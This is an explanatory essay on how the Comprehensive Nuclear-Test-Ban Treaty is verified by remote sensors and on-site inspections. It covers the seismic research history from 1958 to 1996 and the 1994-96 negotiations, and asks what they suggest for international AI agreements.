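# Remote monitoring and on-site inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and what they suggest for AI agreements

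## What the treaty bans, how it is verified and why it is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature in New York two weeks later. Seventy-one states signed on the first day, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the Vienna organization that prepares for the treaty's entry into force. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, so it does not yet legally bind the states that have ratified it. Most of the system for checking compliance already exists. A worldwide network of sensors records signs of explosions and sends data to Vienna every day. The treaty also allows international inspectors to search a suspicious site, but no state can request a search yet, and inspectors have only rehearsed one.

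Governments that wanted to limit AI development by agreement would need a way to check on one another, and they might accept remote monitoring more readily than inspectors inside their data centers. The test ban may be a precedent for starting with remote monitoring, since its sensors are running but its on-site inspections are not. Whether it is one depends on the reasons for that difference, which are partly legal.

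### The ban

Article I of the treaty bans each state party from testing a nuclear weapon by exploding it or setting off "any other nuclear explosion", and requires it to prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. A state party also must not cause, encourage or take part in one (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996, an unofficial copy of the full text).

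Without the words "any other", a state could present a weapon test as an excavation project. Once the treaty has been in force for ten years, a review conference may consider allowing peaceful explosions underground. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and any party could then block the resulting amendment by voting against it.

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but the nuclear powers went on testing underground. The CTBT bans tests in every environment. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) notes that the ban also has no lower limit, so even a very small nuclear explosion breaks it. Any network of instruments has a detection threshold, the smallest explosion it can reliably detect, so the treaty bans some explosions that the network could miss.

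The treaty does not ban weapons work that involves no nuclear explosion, including computer simulation and subcritical experiments, in which nuclear material never reaches a self-sustaining chain reaction. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026), a history from a physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, lists this among the main complaints about the final 1996 draft. Critics thought the states with the most advanced laboratories would give up the least.

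### Four elements of verification

Article IV sets out a verification regime with four elements: an International Monitoring System, consultation and clarification, on-site inspections, and confidence-building measures.

The treaty's sensor network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), is planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and uses four technologies. Seismic stations measure vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations pick up very low-frequency sound in the air. These three can detect and locate a release of energy. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear if enough material escapes. The International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna processes the measurements, sends governments both the data and its analysis, and leaves them to judge whether a state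 has cheated. Governments may also use their own satellites, sensors and other technical intelligence, which the treaty calls national technical means.

Under the treaty's consultation and clarification procedure, a party worried about an event can put questions directly to another party, which must answer within 48 hours. It can also ask through the head of the treaty organization or through the Executive Council, a body of 51 states. The treaty encourages parties to use this procedure before requesting an inspection but does not require it.

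An on-site inspection (OSI) is a search of a limited area by an international team. Its sole purpose is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place in violation of Article I and, as far as possible, to gather facts that might identify who was responsible. A request for an inspection must be based on data from the monitoring system, information from national technical means, or both.

Confidence-building measures are the most modest of the four. Large chemical explosions, such as those in mines, can look like small nuclear tests in seismic data, so parties commit to helping resolve such confusions and calibrate the stations.

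These elements differ greatly in intrusiveness, meaning how much access they require and how much unrelated information they can expose. A seismic station can record an explosion in another country, perhaps thousands of kilometers away, without anyone entering the site, and the record contains little about other activity there. An inspection brings people and equipment into the area itself, which may well be next to military installations unrelated to the alleged test.

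Article IV requires verification to be carried out "in the least intrusive manner possible" that still achieves its objectives effectively and on time. Article II places a similar duty on the treaty organization, and another paragraph of Article IV applies the same principle to inspections. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive procedures wherever they can, and go further only when they need more information to settle the concern. The inspected state may shield secrets unrelated to the inspection, but not to hide a violation.

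The qualification about objectives means that a less intrusive method is acceptable only if it achieves them. The treaty is meant to limit intrusiveness within each element of verification, but it permits a good deal where remote data leave a serious doubt. The phrase should therefore not be read as a preference for sensors over inspectors.

### The 44 states and the nine holdouts

Under Article XIV, the CTBT enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have deposited their ratifications with the UN Secretary-General. Many other treaties require a certain number of ratifications but don't specify which states they must come from.

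The list came from a formula. To be included, a state had to be a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, in June 1996, and to have formally taken part in that year's session. It also had to appear in the International Atomic Energy Agency's table of power reactors or its table of research reactors. Possessing nuclear weapons was not a criterion, so the list includes Bangladesh, Peru and Viet Nam as well as every state that has nuclear weapons today. Any of the 44 can keep the treaty out of force by not ratifying it.

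Ratifications by other states cannot make up for a missing ratification by an Annex 2 state. Tonga's ratification on 7 July 2026 brought the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications (CTBTO, *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing Treaty universalisation*, 2026), up from 187 and 178 in late 2025. It did not change the Annex 2 count, which determines whether the treaty enters into force. Of those states, 35 have ratified and nine have not. The totals were the same in mid-November, when the Russian newspaper Kommersant published *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* (2026), a short guide to the treaty.

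The nine holdouts are in three positions, which The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) also describes.

| Position | Annex 2 states | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan | Signature and ratification |
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States | Ratification |
| Ratified, then withdrew the ratification in 2023 | Russia | A new ratification |

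Seven of the nine states in the table have nuclear weapons. Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states whose ratification still stands. According to Kommersant, Russia withdrew its ratification to put itself on the same footing as the United States; the other states' reasons vary. Six of the nine have signed the treaty and so belong to the body that builds the sensor network. The other three do not belong to it, and they are the only states to have announced nuclear tests since the treaty opened for signature: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea between 2006 and 2017.

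The treaty provides no way to bypass its requirement for entry into force. Article XIV provides for conferences at which the ratifying states consider how to speed up ratification. The UN disarmament office's page *History of the Treaty* lists thirteen such conferences between 1999 and 2023, and a fourteenth met in New York in September 2025. The conferences can urge the holdouts to ratify, but Article XIV gives them no power to shorten the list of states that must ratify. The parties cannot remove the requirement by amendment either, because Article VII allows amendments only after entry into force.

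### A commission to prepare for a treaty

Article IV requires the verification regime to be able to work on the day the treaty enters into force. A global sensor network takes years to build, but the organization meant to run it is not created until that same day.

The signatories got around this by setting up a temporary body, through the CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), which they adopted on 19 November 1996. A state joins the Preparatory Commission automatically when it signs the treaty, as the CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* explains. Ratification is not necessary, so the United States and China are full members. All the members together decide policy. A Provisional Technical Secretariat, which started work in Vienna on 17 March 1997, does the daily business. (The Commission and its secretariat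 commonly go by the name CTBTO, although the permanent organization of that name does not exist yet.)

The Commission's two main tasks are to promote signature and ratification, and to have verification ready when the treaty enters into force. Its founding text, in the Federation of American Scientists' online copy, allows it to spend its members' money on building the data center and the monitoring networks. It may also "operate provisionally as necessary" the center and networks before they are formally commissioned. For inspections, its task is only to prepare a capability for later use. The same text, in the University of Oregon's *Resolutions Adopted By The UN General Assembly*, adds that the Commission should take its decisions by consensus, which gives signatories that have not ratified a real say in how the sensors run.

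### Why the sensors run and inspections do not

To operate provisionally, a sensor needs a host state that agrees to have it, money, and someone to receive the data. The Commission can arrange all of this before the treaty enters into force. The host state owns and operates the station and consents to its data being sent to Vienna. By July 2026 the Commission had certified 307 of the planned 337 facilities.

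The legal steps required for an inspection cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. Only a state party may request an inspection, and in the usual legal sense a state party is a state for which the treaty is in force, so there are currently none. At least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must vote for the request, but the Council does not exist yet. The Conference of the States Parties elects it, and that Conference first meets within 30 days after entry into force. Only states parties have a duty to let inspectors in. Inspectors would also have to establish whether someone has violated Article I, which assumes that Article I is already binding.

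The parts of the verification regime that work today can run on consent and preparatory funds, while the dormant parts need binding duties and the treaty's permanent organs. How intrusive each part is makes no difference. Even a government that would welcome inspectors cannot have a treaty inspection, though it could invite foreign experts on its own terms. The duty to answer a question within 48 hours under consultation and clarification is also without force, although it is about as unintrusive as verification gets. States can still ask each other questions, but nobody has to reply.

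The legal explanation is compatible with intrusiveness also playing a part. In 1996 the signatories arranged for the sensors, but not inspections, to start operating early, and that choice may have been easier because sensors are less intrusive. A dislike of inspections may also keep one or more of the holdouts from ratifying, in which case intrusiveness would block inspections indirectly, by delaying the treaty's entry into force. These are claims about motives, and they can't be settled from the treaty text.

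For now, the inspectors are holding practice exercises. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were in Namibia searching for traces of an imaginary nuclear test. Some played the inspected state and others the states requesting the inspection. Robert Floyd, the Commission's executive secretary, described the exercise in a Kommersant interview, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

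This history leaves open whether states participated in the sensor network because it was not very intrusive. They may have had other reasons for hosting stations, sending data, paying a share of the costs or using the results. For example, the data help with earthquakes and tsunami warnings, and the Commission pays for most of the equipment. It is also uncertain whether states would let others monitor their large-scale computing for AI before accepting binding limits on it. An underground explosion shakes the ground in neighboring countries whether or not the tester cooperates, but it is not clear that training an AI model gives outsiders anything comparable to measure.

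## Scientists test a seismic network before there is a treaty, 1958 to 1996

In 1958 it was not yet clear that outsiders could measure an underground nuclear explosion. Seismologists had records of only one, an American test called Rainier, which had released as much energy as 1,700 tons of TNT (1.7 kilotons) under the Nevada desert the year before. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how governments tried to work out the terms of a test ban from this one example. Starting on 1 July 1958, experts from eight countries spent seven weeks in Geneva discussing how to detect violations. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* (Scoville) describes the conference as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West.

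### Why a full ban seemed to need inspections

The experts readily agreed that instruments could detect tests in the air and in the ocean. Underground tests were harder, because a deep explosion may give off nothing detectable except seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The only way the experts accepted to tell the two apart was by the direction the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. A network needed many sensitive stations to apply this method to small events.

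The size of the network depended on the smallest explosion that governments wanted to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The conference settled on a system close to a British proposal for 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which its author expected to identify 90 percent of events down to five kilotons. That system would leave 20 unidentified events a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one, and someone would have to inspect them on site. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

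Inspections were meant to cover what the sensors could not resolve, so the case for them grew as confidence in the sensors fell. In January 1959, after new underground tests in Nevada, American negotiators reported that the proposed system would reach 90 percent only at about 20 kilotons. American scientists also pointed out that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity.

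The experts met again in late 1959 and split along national lines over the same records, as Barth shows in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. Soviet seismologists left out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers away, which they considered unreliable, while the Americans kept them in. Partly as a result, the Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000. Barth found nothing in the official record to suggest that either side was arguing in bad faith, and the data were poor enough to support both interpretations.

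### Three inspections or seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons, and to inspect about 30 percent of the unidentified events. That meant roughly 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three that August. In November 1961 it withdrew the offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

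The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, came back to the idea in a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts, but would accept no more than two or three inspections a year. Kennedy asked for eight to ten and then, in February 1963, for seven. (The two governments were also arguing about automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil, and there too the Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three.)

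Neither number had a firm technical basis. By 1962 American researchers had cut their estimate of unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union to between 10 and 15 a year. Three inspections would have covered 20 to 30 percent of those, close to the share that American officials in 1960 had thought enough to deter cheating. But the United States had since dropped the magnitude limit from its proposal, so the ban would also have covered smaller explosions, which could be confused with many more earthquakes.

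The dispute over the number of inspections helped to block a comprehensive test ban, but it was probably not the only obstacle. Richards and Zavales judge that a comprehensive ban lacked the votes in the Senate whatever the inspection quota. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American record, notes that even members of Kennedy's administration disagreed about how many inspections were necessary. Schmalberger's *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1991) adds that governments can use verification to hide a lack of political will.

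In July 1963, after 12 days of talks in Moscow, the governments agreed on a narrower ban that left out underground tests. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for inspections. The treaty has no verification provisions, and its parties relied on their own national technical means. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

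In hindsight, leading American advisers underrated seismology. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake sends much stronger waves along the surface. Seismologists worked this out too late to affect the negotiations. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number was about zero.

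### The Group of Scientific Experts

Sweden suggested in 1965 that countries exchange seismic data to detect underground tests. Experts kept meeting occasionally, but after a session in July 1973 two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an insider's history by one of Italy's experts, describes how they got it. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament forum in Geneva, which later became the Conference on Disarmament, set up the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts.

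The forum asked the Group to specify an international monitoring system made up of a global network of seismic stations, links for sending the data, and centers to process them. Experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, both German states, India, Pakistan and other countries attended the early sessions. Countries outside the forum, such as Norway and Australia, took part by invitation. A Chinese expert was attending by 1986. The Soviet members included Ivan Pasechnik, who had criticized the American seismographs in 1959.

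The Group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), published by the London research organization VERTIC, stresses that the Group's research agenda had no connection with political negotiations. American, British and Soviet diplomats resumed talks on a full ban in 1977 and suspended them indefinitely in 1980, but the Group kept meeting, partly because its work was separate from the negotiations.

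The Group also avoided the question that had divided the experts in 1959. Under its design, every country would have access to all the data and decide for itself whether a nuclear test had taken place. The Group's full title included the words "detect and identify", but as late as 1991 it reported that it had not yet addressed how to identify the source of a seismic event. The CTBT divides the work in the same way, with its data center providing the data and governments judging whether an event was a nuclear test.

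### Three trials

The Group ran three large trials, each known as a GSETT, for Group of Scientific Experts Technical Test.

| Trial | Dates | Countries | Stations | Data exchanged | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 37 | 75 | Measurements of signals | Washington, Moscow, Stockholm |
| GSETT-2 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 34 | 60 | Measurements and recordings | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
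| GSETT-3 | January 1995 to February 2000 | More than 50 | 58 primary and 93 auxiliary planned in 1994 | Measurements and recordings, in real time | Arlington, Virginia |

*Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* (Romney, Campanella and colleagues, 1986) is the American center's account of GSETT-1. Carl Romney, its first author, had argued the American case in 1959. In the experiment, analysts in each country measured when a signal arrived and how strong it was, then sent the figures as short messages over the communications system of the world's weather services. The three centers used these figures to work out where each event had happened and sent lists back to everyone.

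Taking part in a trial of the sensors committed a government to very little. It chose which of its stations to nominate and submitted data voluntarily. Underground testing was still allowed, apart from a US-Soviet limit of 150 kilotons, so the data could hardly show that a state had broken a rule. Joining a trial did not mean that a state would later accept the ban. Six of the nine states that now keep the CTBT out of force contributed: Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan, the United States and the Soviet Union, whose place Russia has taken.

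In GSETT-1, the centers received measurements but not the recordings, so they could not easily check a doubtful reading against the original signal. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging recordings as well, and in 1987 the Group agreed to do so in a second trial.

The Group prepared for the test with smaller rehearsals, including one in late 1990 with 24 countries. In its report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), it said that many parts of the system had worked well. The centers received about 65,000 signal detections and more than 80,000 segments of recordings from 42 days of data. But about a fifth of the detections arrived late, and for more than half of them the centers could find no matching event. Final bulletins usually came out a day or two behind a seven-day schedule, and a few were at least fifteen days late. The weather services' circuits did not handle large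 files well. The four centers' results also differed, with only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins appearing in all four.

About half the stations were in or around Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts, and few were in Africa or South America. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research institute, put the trial's worldwide threshold for detecting 90 percent of events at magnitude 4.7. The United States had proposed almost exactly that limit for a treaty in 1960. By formulas that Richards and Zavales cite, magnitude 4.7 corresponds to an explosion of about two kilotons at the main Soviet test site and about nine kilotons in the softer rock of Nevada.

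For GSETT-3 the Group replaced the four centers with one and designed a network for the purpose, with about 50 primary stations and 100 to 150 auxiliary ones. After a year NORSAR (1996) reported that the trial had validated this design, although the system had to handle about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system. Console records that the center in Arlington listed 99,212 events before it closed.

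### What the treaty took over

The CTBT adopted most of the seismic design. In late 1995 the Group met to recommend the treaty's auxiliary stations, according to NORSAR's *Recommendation on Auxiliary Seismic Stations for the IMS Network* (1995). The final text lists 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. The Arlington center transferred its software to Vienna in stages, finishing in early 2002. Many of the scientists also went on to work on the treaty's monitoring system, as staff or as national delegates.

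The other three sensor technologies had no comparable history, because the Group's mandate covered only seismic events. Negotiators had to design the hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide networks between 1994 and 1996, and they modeled them on the seismic network.

Inspections had even less preparatory work to draw on. The British seismologist Peter Marshall presented a concept for them at a workshop in Sicily in 1993, but none of the three trials included one. American and Soviet scientists had visited each other's test sites in 1988 to measure the yield of announced explosions, and rules agreed in 1990 let inspectors attend large tests. Schmalberger points out that this work differs from searching for a secret explosion that could have happened anywhere. By the time negotiations opened in January 1994, scientists had worked together on the seismic network for more than seventeen years.

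### Shared testing and the end of the Cold War

VERTIC credits the Group with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when governments had little interest in one. It also reports the view of Ola Dahlman, who chaired the Group from 1983, that scientists can prepare verification before political negotiations begin or are even promised. The Group's history supports this view, although much of the testimony about its influence comes from its own members.

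Shared measurements also explained why some Soviet tests had seemed to American seismologists to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. In the late 1980s, a private American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences ran seismic stations near the Soviet test site and found that its rock was much harder than Nevada's. Explosions there produced stronger signals for the same yield, so the Soviet tests had looked larger than they were. The project was possible only because the Soviet government let the Americans in.

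It is harder to show that shared testing made the treaty possible. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor a ban as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, yet a ban was still nearly thirty years away. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Corden, in a 2013 article on the treaty, attributes the near-worldwide halt in testing to reduced reliance on nuclear weapons after the Cold War and a general commitment against their spread. NORSAR's *Norway's NDC* (1996) says that one of GSETT-3's main objectives was to supply the treaty negotiators with information, but the Group did not decide on GSETT-3 until 1993, after the politics had already changed.

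Corden also credits decades of research with laying the groundwork for verification, and the two explanations are compatible. The end of the Cold War better explains the timing of the negotiations, but because of the Group's work, governments could adopt a seismic network that scientists from both sides had already tried out, instead of arguing about a hypothetical one as they had in 1959. That work took twenty years, and for most of that time the Group's members had no treaty negotiations to work toward.

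## Negotiating the two halves of verification, 1994 to 1996

When the Conference on Disarmament opened negotiations on the CTBT in January 1994, scientists had already tested a seismic network, but there was only a rough outline of how inspections would work. Rebecca Johnson followed the talks in Geneva and later wrote their history for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. She calls the work on the sensors the most genuinely multilateral part of the negotiation. The talks on inspections went very differently because governments worried about spying and sovereignty. The same governments negotiated both halves under one mandate, so comparing the two can help show whether states find remote monitoring easier to accept than inspectors.

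### A network designed for one kiloton

In the first year, experts led by the British seismologist Peter Marshall compared seven ways of detecting a nuclear explosion. Besides the four that the treaty adopted, they looked at satellites, optical sensors on the ground, and ground sensors for the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion. They drew up six possible networks for explosions of three sizes, and the negotiators chose to design for one kiloton. The treaty lists 50 primary seismic stations. A five-kiloton network would have needed only about 25, and a 100-ton network at least 150.

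Some delegations feared that the nuclear powers would keep testing below whatever yield the designers used. Marshall replied that one kiloton was a practical measure for designing an affordable network, not a threshold in the ban. The scientists were confident that the four technologies together would in practice detect much smaller explosions. They expected uncertainty to deter cheating, because a violator could not know how small an explosion the network could detect.

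The fear had some basis, because during 1994 and much of 1995 the nuclear powers were discussing among themselves how large an explosion the treaty should still allow. Johnson's report for the Acronym Institute, *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), written during the talks, gives their opening positions. The United States wanted to exempt explosions equivalent to up to 1.8 kilograms of TNT and Russia up to ten tons, while France reportedly favored 100 to 300 tons. In August 1995, France and then the United States gave up on an exemption and backed a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, but the monitoring network kept its one-kiloton target.

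Marshall also explained what each technical option would mean for cost and policy, so that delegations without their own specialists could follow the choice. This helped in deciding where to put the stations. Some governments disliked the expense or did not want a station near a sensitive facility. Others were keen to host one because it would bring their scientists into international projects.

### Satellites, gases and aircraft

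The hardest dispute about the sensors was with China. It wanted the network to include satellites and about 60 sensors for the electromagnetic pulse, which it considered essential for detecting explosions at high altitude or in space, and to leave out the infrasound stations. Only Pakistan supported it on satellites. Marshall calculated that 18 satellites would add $2.7 billion to the cost of the system. China countered that, for around $50 million, the organization could put sensors on 45 communications satellites that Motorola already planned to launch. Most delegations thought the organization could get what it needed from national and commercial satellites. More delegations were interested in the pulse sensors, but experts doubted that software could reliably tell a nuclear explosion from lightning. China eventually gave up the satellites, and China and Pakistan stopped opposing infrasound.

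China also became the only delegation in the expert group to oppose including noble gas sensors in the monitoring network. An underground explosion produces radioactive xenon and argon, which can leak to the surface. Austria's ambassador pointed out in March 1996 that these gases might be the only evidence to leave the site of a secret test, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Third Plenary Meeting* (1996). China argued that the sensors would be expensive and would help with underground tests only if they were very close by. It was willing to let inspectors measure the gases on site, so it preferred the more intrusive method to the remote one. China accepted the sensors during the final bargaining, and the treaty provides for them at 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations.

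Russia wanted fewer radionuclide stations and three specially equipped aircraft. It reasoned that violations would be rare, so flying to a suspicious place when necessary would be cheaper than running a full network permanently. Other delegations worried about who would own the aircraft, fly them and decide where they went.

### Russia asks for equal monitoring of the test sites

In January 1996, when most delegations thought the list of stations was more or less complete, Russia asked for four more seismic and radionuclide stations near the nuclear powers' main test sites. It complained that the network would monitor its own site at Novaya Zemlya more closely than the American site in Nevada. Russian officials later confirmed to Johnson that Russia had made the request because of the decision to ban even the smallest explosions. They wanted to be confident that no nuclear power could secretly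 test devices of less than a kiloton at a site that already had the equipment.

Russia was thinking mainly of Nevada, but China objected most loudly. China said the network would already monitor its Lop Nor site more closely than the world average, and that verification had to treat all states equally. Most other states would probably have accepted the Russian request if it had come earlier, but by this point they feared that China would reopen the whole list.

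The United States settled the matter in separate talks with the two governments. One planned seismic station moved from California to Nevada. Another, in Kazakhstan, was to be upgraded and moved nearer the Chinese border, where it could record signals from Lop Nor more clearly. Russia dropped its aircraft in return. According to a British official whom Johnson interviewed, China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, refused to move any station inside China and then opted out of the discussion about the others. The network could therefore monitor Lop Nor more closely without China's consent, whereas an on-site inspection needs the cooperation of the government being inspected.

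### How much the data center should interpret

All sides broadly accepted that governments would judge compliance themselves, but they disagreed about how much the data center should help. The United States, which ran the trial center in Virginia, wanted the data center to process the measurements, list the events and leave all interpretation to governments. Few governments had the staff and computers to interpret the data themselves. The Group of 21, which represented the non-aligned states in the Conference, wanted the center to analyze the data and identify events that were clearly natural.

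In February 1996 Ralph Alewine, the American who coordinated this part of the talks, set out three options. He presented the one closest to the American position as the cheapest, which it was for the organization, but any government that wanted to use the data would have had to pay for its own analysis. Its daily package would have been 50 to 100 megabytes, compared with 5 to 10 under the option with the most analysis.

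Germany was the first Western ally to side publicly with the poorer states. It argued that the three options differed only in how much technical screening the center would do, so all of them left the political judgment to governments. It also argued that it made no sense for every country to duplicate the center's expertise. In May the United States accepted a compromise in which the center would screen out events by standard criteria, apply further filters at a government's request, and give some technical help.

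### Inspections wait until the last year

For two years the talks on inspections dealt mainly with what inspectors would look for. An expert group under an American delegate, John Zucca, reported in December 1994 on the traces a secret test might leave. Its list resembled the one the Geneva experts had drawn up in 1958. Aftershocks and radioactive xenon disappear within weeks, but a crater or an underground cavity lasts much longer. The group did not try to settle who could ask for an inspection, on what evidence, who would decide, or what the inspected state could hide.

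The delegations wrote many papers on these questions, but the papers mostly restated national positions. In June 1996 Mark Moher, the Canadian by then in charge of the inspection talks, told the Conference on Disarmament that many delegations still seemed to be "digging deeper trenches".

Many of the diplomats had recently negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they carried its arguments into the test ban talks. In 1984 the United States had proposed that chemical weapons inspectors should be able to go "anytime, anywhere". When the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, said in 1988 that he was willing to accept this, American officials disagreed with each other, and in 1991 the United States proposed a much weaker procedure. Some observers think the original offer was a bluff, while others think the American military, intelligence agencies and chemical industry started to pay attention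 only when a treaty looked likely. The United States was again the main advocate of strong inspections in the test ban talks, but its record on chemical weapons shows that a government's support for inspections can weaken once it might be inspected itself.

### Who wanted what

The main argument was over how an inspection should start. Under a "red light" rule, an inspection would go ahead unless the Executive Council voted to stop it, while a "green light" rule would require the Council to vote to approve it first. The table gives five states' positions before the final compromises, as the UNIDIR history and the 1996 Acronym report describe them.

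| State | How an inspection should start | Evidence for a request |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Automatically, unless two-thirds of the Council vote to stop it; a simple majority must approve a second phase | Any information, including intercepted communications and human sources |
| China | After mandatory consultation, with a two-thirds vote for each phase | Network data only |
| Russia | A single two-thirds vote within seven days | Network data and similar national measurements, without intercepts or human sources |
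| Israel | Ten days of mandatory consultation, then a single two-thirds vote | Network data, plus national data that governments share with the data center |
| Pakistan | After mandatory consultation, with a vote of two-thirds or three-quarters | Network data only |

The United States designed its proposal to collect evidence before it faded. In the first phase, inspectors would fly over the area, look around it, and measure aftershocks and radioactivity. They would start within a week of the event if possible and finish within two weeks. A longer phase, with more equipment and perhaps drilling, would follow only if doubts remained.

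China liked the idea of phases but wanted a vote before each one, after up to three days of consultation and up to three weeks of consideration and preparation. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, so only about 5 percent of it would be left after three weeks. Pakistan doubted that hurrying was worthwhile, since a careful tester could make the gas leaks and aftershocks negligible. The usual reply was that nobody can predict whether a test will leak, and that the prospect of a quick inspection would discourage cheating.

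Russia saw inspections as essential, but only for exceptional cases. It opposed phases and proposed up to 40 days for an inspection, with 50 more if inspectors needed to drill. Britain also opposed phases, for nearly the opposite reason. It thought an inspection should start automatically if the organization's technical staff found enough evidence, then become more intrusive as necessary without further votes.

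Israel kept a low profile for most of the negotiation and usually stayed close to the United States, but its position on inspections was closer to China's. It feared that hostile neighbors would repeatedly request inspections to get into its nuclear facility at Dimona, so it wanted the organization's technical staff, rather than individual states, to have the main right to request one.

Egypt belonged to the Group of 21, which in June 1995 called for judgments to rest on data from the international network and for only the treaty organization to carry out inspections. The group was reacting partly to an American suggestion that individual states could investigate suspicious events in international waters. Egypt's own firm demand in 1996, which Pakistan shared, was that the treaty should not enter into force unless it bound India, Israel and Pakistan along with the five declared nuclear powers.

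### Intelligence as grounds for a request

The United States said it would not accept a treaty that excluded its national technical means. Its ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, had instructions to get the widest possible range of information admitted. American diplomats often mentioned Iraq, which had hidden a large nuclear weapons program from international inspectors until 1991. They also argued that a cheating state might work out what a known network of sensors would miss, but could not do the same with secret intelligence.

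China and Pakistan said they had been victims of false American intelligence. In 1993, American personnel searched a Chinese ship, the Yin He, for chemical weapons ingredients and found none. India had similar complaints. However, in late 1995 American intelligence apparently leaked to the press that India was preparing a nuclear test, and those reports turned out to be accurate.

Much of this intelligence came from satellites and other remote instruments. China was also asking for satellites in the international network, but it objected to who controlled the information. Sha contrasted the "relatively objective and just" international system with national means that only a few states had.

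Several governments proposed compromises. France suggested that an inspection requested on the basis of network data should go ahead unless the Executive Council voted to stop it (a "red light"), while one requested on national intelligence alone should need the council's approval (a "green light"). South Africa wanted a state that relied on its own intelligence to hand over the unprocessed data for the organization's staff to evaluate. It argued that surveillance would continue whatever the treaty said, so the treaty might as well regulate how states used it. Iran had firmly opposed the use of national intelligence, but its own draft treaty of February 1996 let the staff consider supplementary information.

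### Protecting military sites

Everyone accepted that inspectors should not see military secrets that had nothing to do with a nuclear test. Israel wanted the right to exclude sensitive places from the start. A state that used this right would have to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that no nuclear explosion had taken place there. The United States wanted full access to be the rule and restrictions the exception. Russia, which agreed with the Americans on most technical matters, also wanted to be able to cover equipment, close buildings and keep aircraft away from certain areas.

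The final text allowed overflights and managed access. Neither Israel nor Russia thought it met all their concerns, but other delegations persuaded them not to reopen the matter.

### The final trade

On 28 May 1996 Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the negotiations, presented a draft under which an inspection would need the approval of a simple majority of the Executive Council. The United States had wanted inspections, at least in their first phase, to go ahead unless the Council voted to stop them, but said it could accept the draft's rule. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, said his country could not, arguing that sending inspectors into a country was a matter of substance and that other decisions of substance required a two-thirds majority.

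Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept a three-fifths majority if China accepted national intelligence as grounds for an inspection request, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). The United States refused to go above a simple majority. Ramaker kept the simple majority in his text of 28 June, which he meant to be final, and Sha repeated that China could not sign.

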